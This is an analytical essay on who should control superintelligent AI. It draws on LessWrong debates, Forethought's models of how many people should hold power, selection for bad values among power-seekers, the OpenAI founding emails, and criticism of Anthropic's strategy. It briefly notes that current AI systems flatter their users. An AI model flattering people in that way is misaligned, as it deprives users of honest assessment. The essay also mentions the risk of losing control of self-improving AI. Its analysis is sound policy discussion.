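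Herd wrote the essay to extend a debate with the LessWrong user cousin_it, who expects control by one or a few people to end terribly. Cousin_it cites Leopold, who was good to the Belgians but horrible to the Congolese at the same time. Differences in character can't explain the contrast, because he was the same man in both cases. Cousin_it attributes it to Leopold's greater power over the Congolese, while Herd points to the profit from rubber. The case can't show which explanation is right, because the Congolese were both more defenceless than the Belgians and more profitable to exploit.

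Cousin_it's other argument is harder to answer from history. A ruler who needs nothing from his subjects has no practical reason either to harm them or to keep them. He might prefer to create new beings that suit him better, or keep some of his subjects and discard the rest. Even a well-meaning ruler might impose a religion or an ideology on everyone, and nobody could stop him.

The two also disagree about flattery. Cousin_it thinks rulers have always wanted yes-men and will want a yes-man AI too. Herd admits that current AI systems flatter their users, but he doubts that a superintelligence would do so by accident. A ruler would have to tell it to soften its criticism, and would remember doing so. But Herd concedes in a footnote that leaders collect flatterers, avoid people who raise painful questions, and may well give their AI that instruction. This is a big concession, because the ruler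 is supposed to improve in large part through honest advice.

Herd thinks it would be worse for most people to have advanced AI than for a few to control it. He argues that if most people had AI able to improve itself and invent weapons, defenders would need an answer to every possible weapon, and whoever was vicious enough to strike first might win. Preventing this would require close surveillance of computers and workshops everywhere, which would concentrate power in the people running the surveillance. Herd therefore thinks that the fewer people control such AI at first, the better, though he would prefer a small cooperative group to one person because a group is less likely to leave a terrible person in full control. He has no such objection to sharing weaker AI widely.

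Cousin_it replies that defences improve along with weapons, so if someone makes a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI can design the cure. He adds that India suffered repeated famines under British rule and none on the same scale after independence, which suggests that people do better when they control their own affairs. Neither of them wants a handful of competing overlords, because those who spend the least on ordinary people might win. Both would rather have nobody build superintelligence for now, or have developers build it to follow human morality instead of particular people's orders.

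Herd's argument against giving everyone dangerous AI is stronger than his argument for giving it to very few people, because a public body that answers to courts and voters could also restrict access. Herd says it would be much better if a democratic system directed the group in control. Keeping such a body in charge would be difficult, though, because the AI system could make its operators independent of that body.

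### Whether a dictator would choose a good future after reflection

Herd's forecast depends on what rulers would want after thinking for a very long time. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (April 2026), Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked the same question about Putin, whom he considers a pretty bad man. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, which here means what Putin would choose if he had everything he wanted, no longer had to defend his position, and could learn any fact and make himself wiser.

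Habryka thinks people exaggerate how evil their enemies are. He accepts that dictators tend to be worse than other people, but argues that reaching the top of an autocracy selects much more strongly for competence than for evil. Many of a dictator's worst acts, such as crushing rivals and buying off cronies, are also necessary to stay in power. Putin has friends, presumably loves some people, and shares much of the ordinary human sense of beauty. A ruler like him might torture his enemies forever, but Habryka believes that very few people would create trillions of new victims, and that the good in the rest of the universe would outweigh the harm.

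His claim is mainly comparative. He would prefer the universe that Putin would choose after reflection to an empty one, or to one chosen by a random animal or a current AI model after the same process. He uses this to criticise people who would rather race to build AI than risk a Chinese victory, since he thinks almost any human winner would be better than losing control to AI. He also warns against rewarding whoever races fastest.

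In the comments, Habryka guessed that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil. That is compatible with a fairly weak correlation between power and bad values. In the bell-curve model, if r were −0.22, the most powerful of 100 million people would be at about the 90th percentile for evil on average. Habryka was more than 90% confident that Putin would not fill the future with people to terrorise, and put the chance that Putin has an active taste for torture at about 3%.

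Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong commenter, thought Habryka underestimated how much people enjoy dominating others. Ruthenis argued that some people like having an outgroup to be cruel to, and that their ideal world might include one. A religious believer who lost faith in God might still want sinners in hell, having come to believe that a just world is one where they suffer. Ruthenis also described a purely selfish ruler who stores most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keeps a small court at his mercy. In that future, the terror would be on roughly the same scale as the happiness. Ruthenis preferred human extinction to giving Putin such power.

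Vengefulness might also survive reflection. Habryka regards obsessive hatred as a mental habit that a wiser person would drop. But another commenter described a man who sees that giving up his hatred would spare his enemy some pain, so he takes care to keep it. On this view, greater insight could help him protect the hatred. The commenter also noted that Stalin and the Kims in North Korea became more brutal as the checks on them disappeared.

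Zach Stein-Perlman raised the more basic problem that a ruler might never reflect at all. People dislike changing their minds, and Putin might ignore an AI adviser that contradicted his convictions. Habryka answered that Putin understands the value of intelligence and information, and that staying the same for centuries would take deliberate effort. However, someone can become much better informed without questioning what he wants. A ruler might even have his AI systems preserve his current values, since he would see any change in them as a loss.

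The order of events could also matter. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply posted on LessWrong three weeks later, describes a hypothetical in which Hitler gains unlimited knowledge and unlimited control over his own mind. He might discover that Jews had not caused the things he blamed on them, unless he gained the self-control first and made his hatred permanent before he learned anything. The essay gives a very rough guess that 5–50% of people would still hurt others for non-strategic reasons after becoming all-powerful and completely secure.

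That figure is far above Habryka's 3%, partly because it covers different behaviour. Many people might take revenge on a few enemies, or even a whole group, while making life good for everyone else. One critic of the 5–50% estimate thought that range was conceivable for limited revenge, but that fewer than 5% of people would want large-scale suffering. The share who would want large-scale suffering matters much more for a future that spans galaxies.

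In the same discussion, a critic questioned the essay's assumption that people who enjoy hurting others are overrepresented at the top because decent people give up opportunities that require hurting someone. The critic objected that this confuses willingness with enjoyment. Baseball players have to run, but that doesn't mean baseball favours people who love running, since running takes time away from batting. Likewise, someone who hurts people for pleasure may waste resources and make needless enemies, while someone who does it only when it helps them would rise faster. The critic accepted that sadists may seek powerful positions because they enjoy what they can do there.

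If that is right, contests for power select mainly for callousness, and any excess of sadists comes from self-selection. That would help Herd's argument, because callous rulers are the most likely to become harmless under abundance. A commenter with a view similar to Herd's guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and that selection might raise this to about 10% among those who could gain control of superintelligence. By Bayes' rule, people with more sadism than empathy would have to be about 11 times as likely as others to reach that position. In the bell-curve model with one-in-a-million selection, that increase again requires an r of about −0.22. At r = −0.04, the best estimate from Anderson's data, the share would be under 2%, and at −0.3 it would be about 19%. All of these figures depend on the guessed starting share of 1%.

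### How many people should hold power

If giving power to one person is a gamble, dividing it among many might be safer. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses several simple models to estimate how many power-holders would give the best chance of a nearly ideal future.

In the main model, three types of power-holder divide the resources of space. Bodhisattvas, named after the compassionate figures of Buddhism, want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. Rivals also want vast resources, but for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched wilderness. Easygoers, who are by far the most common, want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and don't care much about anything further away. Bodhisattvas and rivals can therefore get the distant galaxies from them in exchange for little, and split them. The future then has B/(R + B) of its possible value,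 where B is the number of bodhisattvas and R is the number of rivals. For example, three bodhisattvas and one rival give 75%.

Suppose that a share p of the population are bodhisattvas and a share q are rivals. If N people chosen at random hold power, the expected value is:

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the group includes at least one bodhisattva or rival. The fraction in front is the share that bodhisattvas can then expect. Forethought's example sets both p and q at one in 10,000. Ten holders then achieve 0.1% of the possible value on average, 1,000 achieve 9%, and 10,000 achieve 43%. Adding more holders cannot raise the average above 50%.

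By this very demanding standard, a future in which easygoers live happily in the Milky Way but nobody uses the rest of the universe well is worth almost nothing. Herd and Habryka would both call that future a success. Someone could therefore share their optimism about a single ruler and still conclude from Forethought's model that one ruler would waste nearly all the value the future could have.

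A second model covers goods that everyone values a little but nobody would fund alone. If each person values a unit spent on the shared good at a fraction m of a unit spent on a private project, and N people agree to contribute one unit each, then each person gets a benefit of m × N. The deal is worth making if N is at least 1/m. If m is a thousandth, for example, the deal needs at least 1,000 people. Forethought guesses that m could be anything from one in a million to 1, so larger groups help, up to about a million people.

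Forethought also expects power-holders to think better when equals disagree with them, and Herd's lone ruler would have no equals. Most of that benefit comes from going from one power-holder to between ten and 100. Increasing the number to about 10,000 makes it more likely that someone will develop the best case for a rare but important moral idea.

Adding people is dangerous because one of them might be a destroyer, someone able and willing to ruin everything, for instance by triggering a physical catastrophe that spreads through space. Forethought thinks it unlikely that one person could do this, and guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers. With that range in the main model, adding power holders improves the outcome until there are about 10,000 of them, and worsens it after that.

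Together, the models suggest that the optimal number of people holding power is between 10,000 and 1,000,000. Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups is more important than preventing looser forms of concentration, such as growing wealth inequality. It admits that the figures are very sensitive to guesses, and thinks the true optimum is probably higher because the models leave out unfairness and selection.

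The table shows this report's own calculations of how selection changes the main model's results. In the first case, holders are random people, of whom one in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival, and one in a million is a destroyer. In the second, selection makes bodhisattvas a fifth as common and destroyers ten times as common. It leaves rivals unchanged, since people with vast ambitions may seek power as eagerly as anyone. These multipliers are invented. The third case keeps the second case's holders but adds checks that prevent any destroyer from acting alone.

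| Number of holders | Random holders | Selected holders | Selected holders with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 11% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 6.1% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 18% | under 0.01% | 17% |

Selection lowers the best number of holders only from about 27,000 to about 21,000, but it cuts the value at the best number from 48% to 12%. Adding more holders of the same kind can't make up the difference, and without checks it soon lowers the value further. Checks make a large group safe, but the value still can't exceed 17%, because rivals outnumber bodhisattvas by five to one. In this example, selection is mainly a reason to choose different holders, rather than to change how many there are.

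Other assumptions would favour checks. If selection left bodhisattvas as common as rivals but made destroyers 100 times as common, the best attainable value without checks would be 19%, reached with about 5,500 holders. Stopping destroyers from acting alone would raise the limit to 50%. In the model of shared goods, selection is also a reason to have more holders. If power-seekers value the shared good at a ten-thousandth of their own projects instead of a thousandth, funding it takes a group of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

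In practice, the number of people who hold power affects what kind of people they are, because sharing power more widely weakens the selection, though only slowly if people still have to compete for a place. If the correlation between power and values were −0.3, the ten people with the highest power scores among the world's roughly six billion adults would average 1.8 standard deviations below the mean in values, and the top million would still average 1.15 below. A compulsory lottery would remove this gap whether it chose ten people or a million. But ten people chosen by lot would include few rare types, and one of them might still be dangerous, so any small group would need strong checks.

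## Whether a well-meaning person or group should seek power

A decent person should avoid power if it corrupts people, but should try to get it first if corrupt people are the ones who tend to gain it. Cotra suspects that the second possibility is closer to the truth, and the experiments tend to support this. She also takes seriously the idea that power corrupts, because people who want favours stop telling a powerful person the truth, and someone used to a comfortable life finds it harder to give up. But she thinks that few people have clearly sought power to improve the world, and that many of those who did turned out fine.

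A reader who commented on her essay agreed that the corrupt gain power but drew the opposite conclusion. The reader argued that people don't fully know their own values, so "the selves that acquire power may be mostly bad". The reader imagined having a 5% chance of gaining power and a 10% chance of being evil. If evil people are much more likely to gain power, the chance that the reader is evil might be 30–50% in the cases where the reader gains it. The reader concluded that they shouldn't seek power.

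### The selves who win

Suppose 1,000 women are thinking of running for office, and all have the same evidence about their own characters. Each correctly estimates a 10% chance that she has bad values, so 100 of them do. If those 100 win 16% of the time and the other 900 win 4% of the time, there will be 16 winners with bad values and 36 with good values, so 31% of the winners will have bad values. If women with bad values were nine times as likely to win as the others, rather than four times, half of the winners would have bad values.

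None of these women can tell which group she is in. Her decision to run changes who governs only if she wins, so she should plan around the 31% and not the 10%. Similarly, whoever wins an auction has probably overestimated what the item is worth, and a sensible bidder allows for this before bidding.

A factor of four is plausible only if the correlation between values and power is fairly strong. In the bell-curve model with r = −0.3, the worst tenth of people are four times as likely as everyone else to reach the top 1% in power, and nine times as likely to reach the top one in 40,000. At r = −0.04, the best estimate from Anderson's data, they are only 1.2 times as likely to reach the top 1%. The woman's 10% then rises to 12%, which gives her little reason not to seek power.

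She may also learn about her own character before the result comes in. If bad people win mainly because they want office more, she can already see how much she wants it, and she learns little more from winning. If they win by lying and sabotaging, she can notice whether she is doing either. The 31% applies to someone who has learned nothing about her character from her campaign.

### Someone else would usually have the job

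The reader's reply leaves out the person who would have the power if she didn't take it, who would also have come through a contest. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to her rival having bad values, perhaps because of his record, and that bad values make him four times as likely to win, as they do for her. If he gets the post, there is a 63% chance that he has bad values, compared with 31% for her if she gets it, so she should still run.

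Selection multiplies both people's odds of being bad by the same number, so it can't change which of them is less likely to be bad. In this example it widens the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 32. Two things could remove her advantage. First, the default holder might not have competed, as with an heir or an official chosen by lot. His probability of being bad then stays at 30% while hers rises to 31%, so she is no improvement. Second, she might have no good reason to think she is better than her rival. If both start at 10%, both end at 31%, and replacing him with her doesn't reduce the risk.

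Decent people have a further reason not to give up contested posts too readily. Scrupulous people are the most likely to worry that they might secretly be bad, while someone who simply wants to be obeyed won't worry about it. If the worry makes decent people half as likely to run, bad people become eight times as likely as decent people to win, instead of four times, and the chance that a winning rival is bad rises from 63% to 77%.

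### Taking a post and creating one

The reply under Cotra's essay is strongest against seeking created power, meaning power that nobody would hold, or that would stay dispersed, if a given person did not acquire it. Acquiring such power does not keep it from a worse rival, so the full risk that that person is bad counts against acquiring it.

To compare the cases, set the value of leaving the power dispersed at zero. A good holder adds G and a bad one does harm H. Let p be the chance that she has bad values if she wins, d the chance that the default holder does, s the chance that anybody would hold the power without her, and c the cost of her attempt. She should seek the power if:

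(1 − p) × G − p × H − c > s × [(1 − d) × G − d × H]

The left side is what the world can expect if she wins, and the right side is what it can expect otherwise. A contender's campaign does harm even if she loses, so c is that harm divided by her chance of winning, which makes it comparable to the other terms. A campaign that does harm worth 0.01 and succeeds one time in 20 has a c of 0.2.

The table assumes that a bad holder does three times as much harm as a good one does good. It keeps her starting chance of being bad at 10% and the default holder's at 30%, and leaves out c. The values are in units of G.

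| How many times likelier bad people are to win | Value if she holds the power | Value if the default holder does | Her gain in a contested post | Her gain from created power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.60 | −0.20 | +0.80 | +0.60 |
| 4 | −0.23 | −1.53 | +1.30 | −0.23 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −2.18 | +1.18 | −1.00 |

If seeking power did not select for worse values, she should want both kinds of power. Selection by a factor of four strengthens her case for the contested post but removes her case for the created one.

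Suppose she is a police officer and the chief of her town's force is retiring. Somebody will get the job, so s is 1 and the inequality simplifies to (d − p) × (G + H) > c. She should apply unless the contest itself would do harm worth more than 1.30. Her reason for applying is stronger if a bad chief could do more damage.

Suppose instead that she could persuade the government to merge ten independent forces under one new commissioner, and that she would be the obvious choice for the job. If she says nothing, the forces stay separate and s is 0. Her expected value in the job is −0.23, so she should not propose the merger even if lobbying for it would take no money or effort. The post would also still exist after she left. If she serves the first of five terms and the usual kind of contest winner serves the other four, the average value per term is −1.27.

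Most real cases fall between these two, because somebody else might have the same idea. On these figures, she should try for the new post if there is more than a 15% chance that a default holder would otherwise create and fill it. If her attempt itself lowers the total value by 0.5, the threshold rises to 48%. People who want power have an obvious motive to overestimate this chance, and their estimate is usually harder to check than their opinion of a rival they know.

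Contests that demand harmful acts weaken her case in two ways. First, the acts do damage, which raises c. Cotra thinks a person can more or less make up for this damage later with the good that the power allows, provided the acts were neither illegal nor strongly against society's norms. Cotra counts working at an AI company as an example, and says many people in her circles disagree. Second, bad people are more willing to do harmful things, so a contest that rewards such acts also raises the factor. This makes the good that was supposed to make up for the damage less likely.

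Even a good person may not use power well. Another of Cotra's readers described the temptation to keep saving influence for a more important occasion. The reader's example was Republican politicians and staff who thought Donald Trump unfit to be president but said so only in private to preserve their influence. For most of them, the reader wrote, the occasion never came. Because waiting is sometimes right, people can always find an excuse to keep waiting.

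She can improve her case for created power by making the power easier to take away. If courts, elections or a board could limit the harm from a bad commissioner to 1 instead of 3, her expected value would rise from −0.23 to +0.38. This helps only if the checks would still work should she turn out to be bad, since a bad holder may start by trying to remove them.

### Sincere revolutionaries

All of these figures start from the woman's estimate of her own values. If people with bad values are just as confident that they are good as everyone else is, her confidence is no evidence that her values are good, and she should use the figure for the whole population instead.

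The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested an evolutionary reason to expect this. Among our ancestors, a man who gained power and used it to take more wives and give his children more meat would have left more descendants. But he would have won few followers by announcing this plan, and people are not perfect liars. Evolution could therefore have favoured young men who honestly believed that the current chief was corrupt and that the tribe needed new leadership. Once in charge, such a man would find that he enjoyed power and felt he deserved some reward for his trouble, even though he had never planned to abuse his position. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argues more generally that people may sincerely do something for the good of others, and that doing it then triggers other evolved tendencies that benefit themselves.

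Yudkowsky gave a small example of the temptation from his own life. While writing about what it was like to be the subject of a reporter's unfair article, he realised that he could make the reporter look bad and nobody would correct him, and he felt a great surge of pleasure. It passed after he resisted for a few minutes. He concluded that people can beat the temptation, but that someone who has done so should look for ways to avoid seizing power rather than treat their success as a licence to rule. He allowed that a person might in theory have no ethical choice but to take power, but thought anyone claiming to be in that position should have to overcome a lot of scepticism.

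Yudkowsky himself raised what he considered the main objection, that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be egalitarian and have no powerful chief to overthrow, but the anthropology doesn't settle this against him. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* describes how tribes restrained leaders with ridicule, disobedience, desertion and even assassination, which they would hardly have needed if nobody had tried to dominate them. It adds that groups tolerate dominant leaders more when competing with other groups. In *The Perpetual Struggle*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that people who build hierarchies and people who resist them have always used moral claims as weapons. Buchanan's argument fits an honest rebel as well as it fits Yudkowsky's revolutionary, and neither work shows that rebels' sincerity evolved because it helped them exploit power later.

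Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that people vary. Twin studies find that genes explain some of the variation in how generously people play money-sharing games, so one person may be much safer with power than another. Institutions also differ in whom they promote. Other readers suggested that many tyrants never betrayed their ideals. A young Stalin might have agreed in advance that saving communism justified filling the camps. If so, checking himself for selfishness would not have warned him, because the danger was in what he wanted for the world.

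The most common reply was that if everyone is corruptible, one may as well take power, since the next person would be no better. This is the default-holder argument again, and it holds only if someone else would take the power. When George Washington declined to become a king, no one else became king in his place. A ruler corrupted by power also fails by the standards he started with, which gives him a reason not to seek it even if his rivals are just as corruptible.

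Memories of resisting temptation are poor evidence for anyone estimating their own chance of being bad. One of Yudkowsky's critics pointed out that people who know that power corrupts like to collect stories of the times they behaved well, and that an abusive leader may have a dozen of them. Other people's judgements should be better evidence, though they can be fooled too. The best evidence is probably good conduct that required a sacrifice when nobody was watching, but this is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

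### When any one of several people can act

People with good values may still create power when they shouldn't, because of what Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose that several well-meaning groups could each do something that affects everybody, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus, and that each acts if it estimates that the benefit is positive. Only one group has to reach that estimate for the recipe to be published. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one will mistakenly judge a harmful action to be beneficial.

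Suppose several well-meaning and careful groups each estimate the value of an action that would do 1 unit of harm, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each group has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is beneficial. The chance that at least one group makes this mistake is 58% with five groups and 82% with ten.

One group can found a new centre of power even if every other group decides against it. If ten idealistic groups could each do so and nine hold back, the group that goes ahead will tend to be the one with the highest opinion of itself. A contested post is different, because someone will fill it whatever any one candidate decides.

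Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give up some independence by pooling their estimates, following the majority, or leaving the decision to a body with the authority to make it. If the ten groups acted on the average of their estimates, they would make the mistake less than once in a thousand cases. That low rate depends heavily on their errors being independent. Groups that have read the same books and hired one another's staff will tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging won't remove those. A rule that lets any member block an action creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic group can then stop something worthwhile.

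### Power won by a movement

Well-meaning people often seek power together, for example by funding candidates, placing sympathisers in government, or starting a company. A member who doubts her own motives may feel safer in a group whose values she trusts, but the members who end up using the power are mostly the ones who wanted it.

Suppose that a movement's members have values one standard deviation better than the public's on average, with the same spread, and that the most ambitious one in 1,000 lead it. If the correlation (r) between ambition and good values within the movement is −0.3, the leaders' values average about the same as the public's. If r is −0.04, the leaders keep 87% of the movement's advantage. The idealism of ordinary members is therefore good evidence about the leaders' values only if ambition and values are nearly unrelated.

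Success may also change who joins a movement. One with money and connections attracts people who want them, and those people have every reason to learn its vocabulary. A movement that believes in an enormous future benefit can justify almost anything to reach it, so it may gain power faster than rival movements with more scruples.

Critics of power-seeking by altruistic movements recommend deep scepticism whenever the answer to "what would do the most good?" is "give people like me more power". They argue that pursuing influence gradually changes members' habits, friends and sense of what is normal, and that movements then use much of their influence to protect it. Defenders reply that the case for having influence is simple and strong, which leaves less room for self-deception, and that the damage is serious mostly when seeking power becomes a movement's main activity. The two sides disagree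 about whether a careful group can avoid these effects or only slow them. There is little systematic evidence either way, but a movement could gather some by having outsiders compare the members it promotes with those it passes over.

### OpenAI and the "AGI dictatorship"

Several AI companies began with a version of the default-holder argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that "if it's going to happen anyway," it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of correspondence released largely through a lawsuit between the two men. Musk particularly feared DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

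The founders said they meant to spread power. In drafts of OpenAI's launch statement, both men warned against concentrating AI in a few hands. In 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, told a journalist's fact checker that if many agents had similar abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. But in June 2015 Altman had also proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world, with five people deciding what that meant in unclear cases. Ilya Sutskever, the company's leading scientist, wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because an unscrupulous person with enough hardware might otherwise copy it. Each of these steps has a sensible reason, but together they lead away from spreading power and towards a small group holding it on everyone's behalf.

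In 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed they needed a company that could raise billions of dollars, then argued over who would control it. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He had told them he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it was very important to him. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose, especially when they could build one that prevented this.

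They distinguished the two kinds of power, treating Google's lead as a reason to compete with Google but not to give one person control of the competitor. They also addressed the problem of self-knowledge by offering to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves "easily firable". They admitted that the prospect of money within two or three years had kept them from raising the question of control sooner. In the same email they told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motive.

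Musk proposed less absolute control than the phrase "AGI dictatorship" suggests. He had written a week earlier that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He wanted a board of 12 to 16 people with "strong & sensible morals", on which he would have a quarter of the influence, and he thought he and his allies should probably lose if everyone else on it opposed them. The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether someone who starts with control would give it up. Musk answered the September email by ending the discussions. OpenAI (2024) published these exchanges in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while it was fighting his lawsuit, and chose what to include. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that a jury rejected the suit in May 2026, but we can't infer from the verdict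 who would have been the better steward.

According to OpenAI, Musk left saying that Google needed a serious competitor and that he would build one himself. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with a stronger emphasis on safety, and Musk started xAI in 2023. An argument first made for one alternative to Google has thus helped to justify several, and with each new company, the next group of founders has another organization to worry about leaving power to.

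### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

Anthropic has the most developed version of the argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set it out in October 2026 in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints and discusses the reply. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top" and argues that Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He says experience has taught him that this works far better when the company is at the frontier of AI development.

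An example with invented numbers shows when the strategy reduces risk. Three developers are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and each has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it does. A careful fourth developer, with a 10% chance, joins them and is as likely to win as the others. The overall risk falls from 20% to 17.5%. If the extra competition makes all four hurry and adds 2.5 percentage points to each developer's risk, the overall risk returns to 20%. If the other three instead follow the newcomer's example and take precautions that cut their risk to 16% each, the overall risk falls to 14.5%. Because the newcomer is only one of four possible winners, its effect on the other three can easily matter more than its own carefulness.

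Amodei argues that Anthropic has made sacrifices for its principles. He cites its support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when backing regulation was politically dangerous, as well as strict biological safeguards, a delayed release of its Mythos model, and a donation of 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit. Calvin cites counterevidence, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, a revised safety policy that drops the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally, and a company remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei regards the spending as ordinary business and defends the policy change as necessary flexibility. He accepts that Anthropic could have handled some of the other items better, and he welcomes harsh criticism of companies as large as his.

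A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its values than its mission statement, but only to the extent that a company with worse values would be less likely to make them. Suppose a well-meaning company would make a certain sacrifice 80% of the time, and a power-hungry one would make it 40% of the time in the hope of a better reputation. If we initially put the chance that a company has bad values at 31%, seeing it make the sacrifice lowers that to 18%. If it then breaks a promise that a power-hungry company is twice as likely to break, the chance returns to 31%. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of Amodei's examples was a nefarious scheme, though he believes other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several of them.

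On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It criticises Anthropic for trying to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite the company's own warnings that people could lose control of such AI or that a few of them could use it to dominate everyone else. It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It calls on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, and that the share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record.

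Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories disagree about almost everything but all fear a company that has convinced itself that its dominance is good for everyone. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that they range from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. People with such different views are unlikely to share a single bias against Anthropic, or to agree on what it should do instead. Some run their own AI companies and so have an interest in a rival's reputation, though many more are academics.

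The two sides disagree most directly about lobbying. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic worked to weaken safety bills, while Amodei says it argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Both claims could be true of different bills. Mowshowitz, who often praises the company, thought a federal bill Anthropic drafted in 2026 was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

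The statement's main charge is harder to settle with documents, because it depends on s, the chance that someone else would build the same thing. If rivals would have self-improving AI within months anyway, Anthropic is competing for power that someone would hold anyway, and its critics need to show that it is no better than the others. If its work brings the technology forward by years, it is creating that power. The argument that someone else would build it also weakens as a company pulls ahead. A company that is far behind can fairly claim that someone else will hold the power if it stops, but the leader could use some of its lead to slow down and still be first. The abandoned commitments to pause therefore matter to both sides. Critics saw them as a test of whether Anthropic would use a lead this way, while Amodei thinks rigid promises would prevent a company from responding to its competitors.

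In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, says he doesn't know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one could do it more safely than competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. He argues that if a company says it is building superintelligence only because others would, it should work hard for an agreement that nobody will build it, and tell the public plainly how large it thinks the danger is. Soares accuses Amodei of changing the subject when a television interviewer asked whether AI could kill everyone. Amodei could reply that Anthropic has supported laws and export controls. If such efforts ensured that no rival would build superintelligence, Anthropic would lose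 its main reason for building it.
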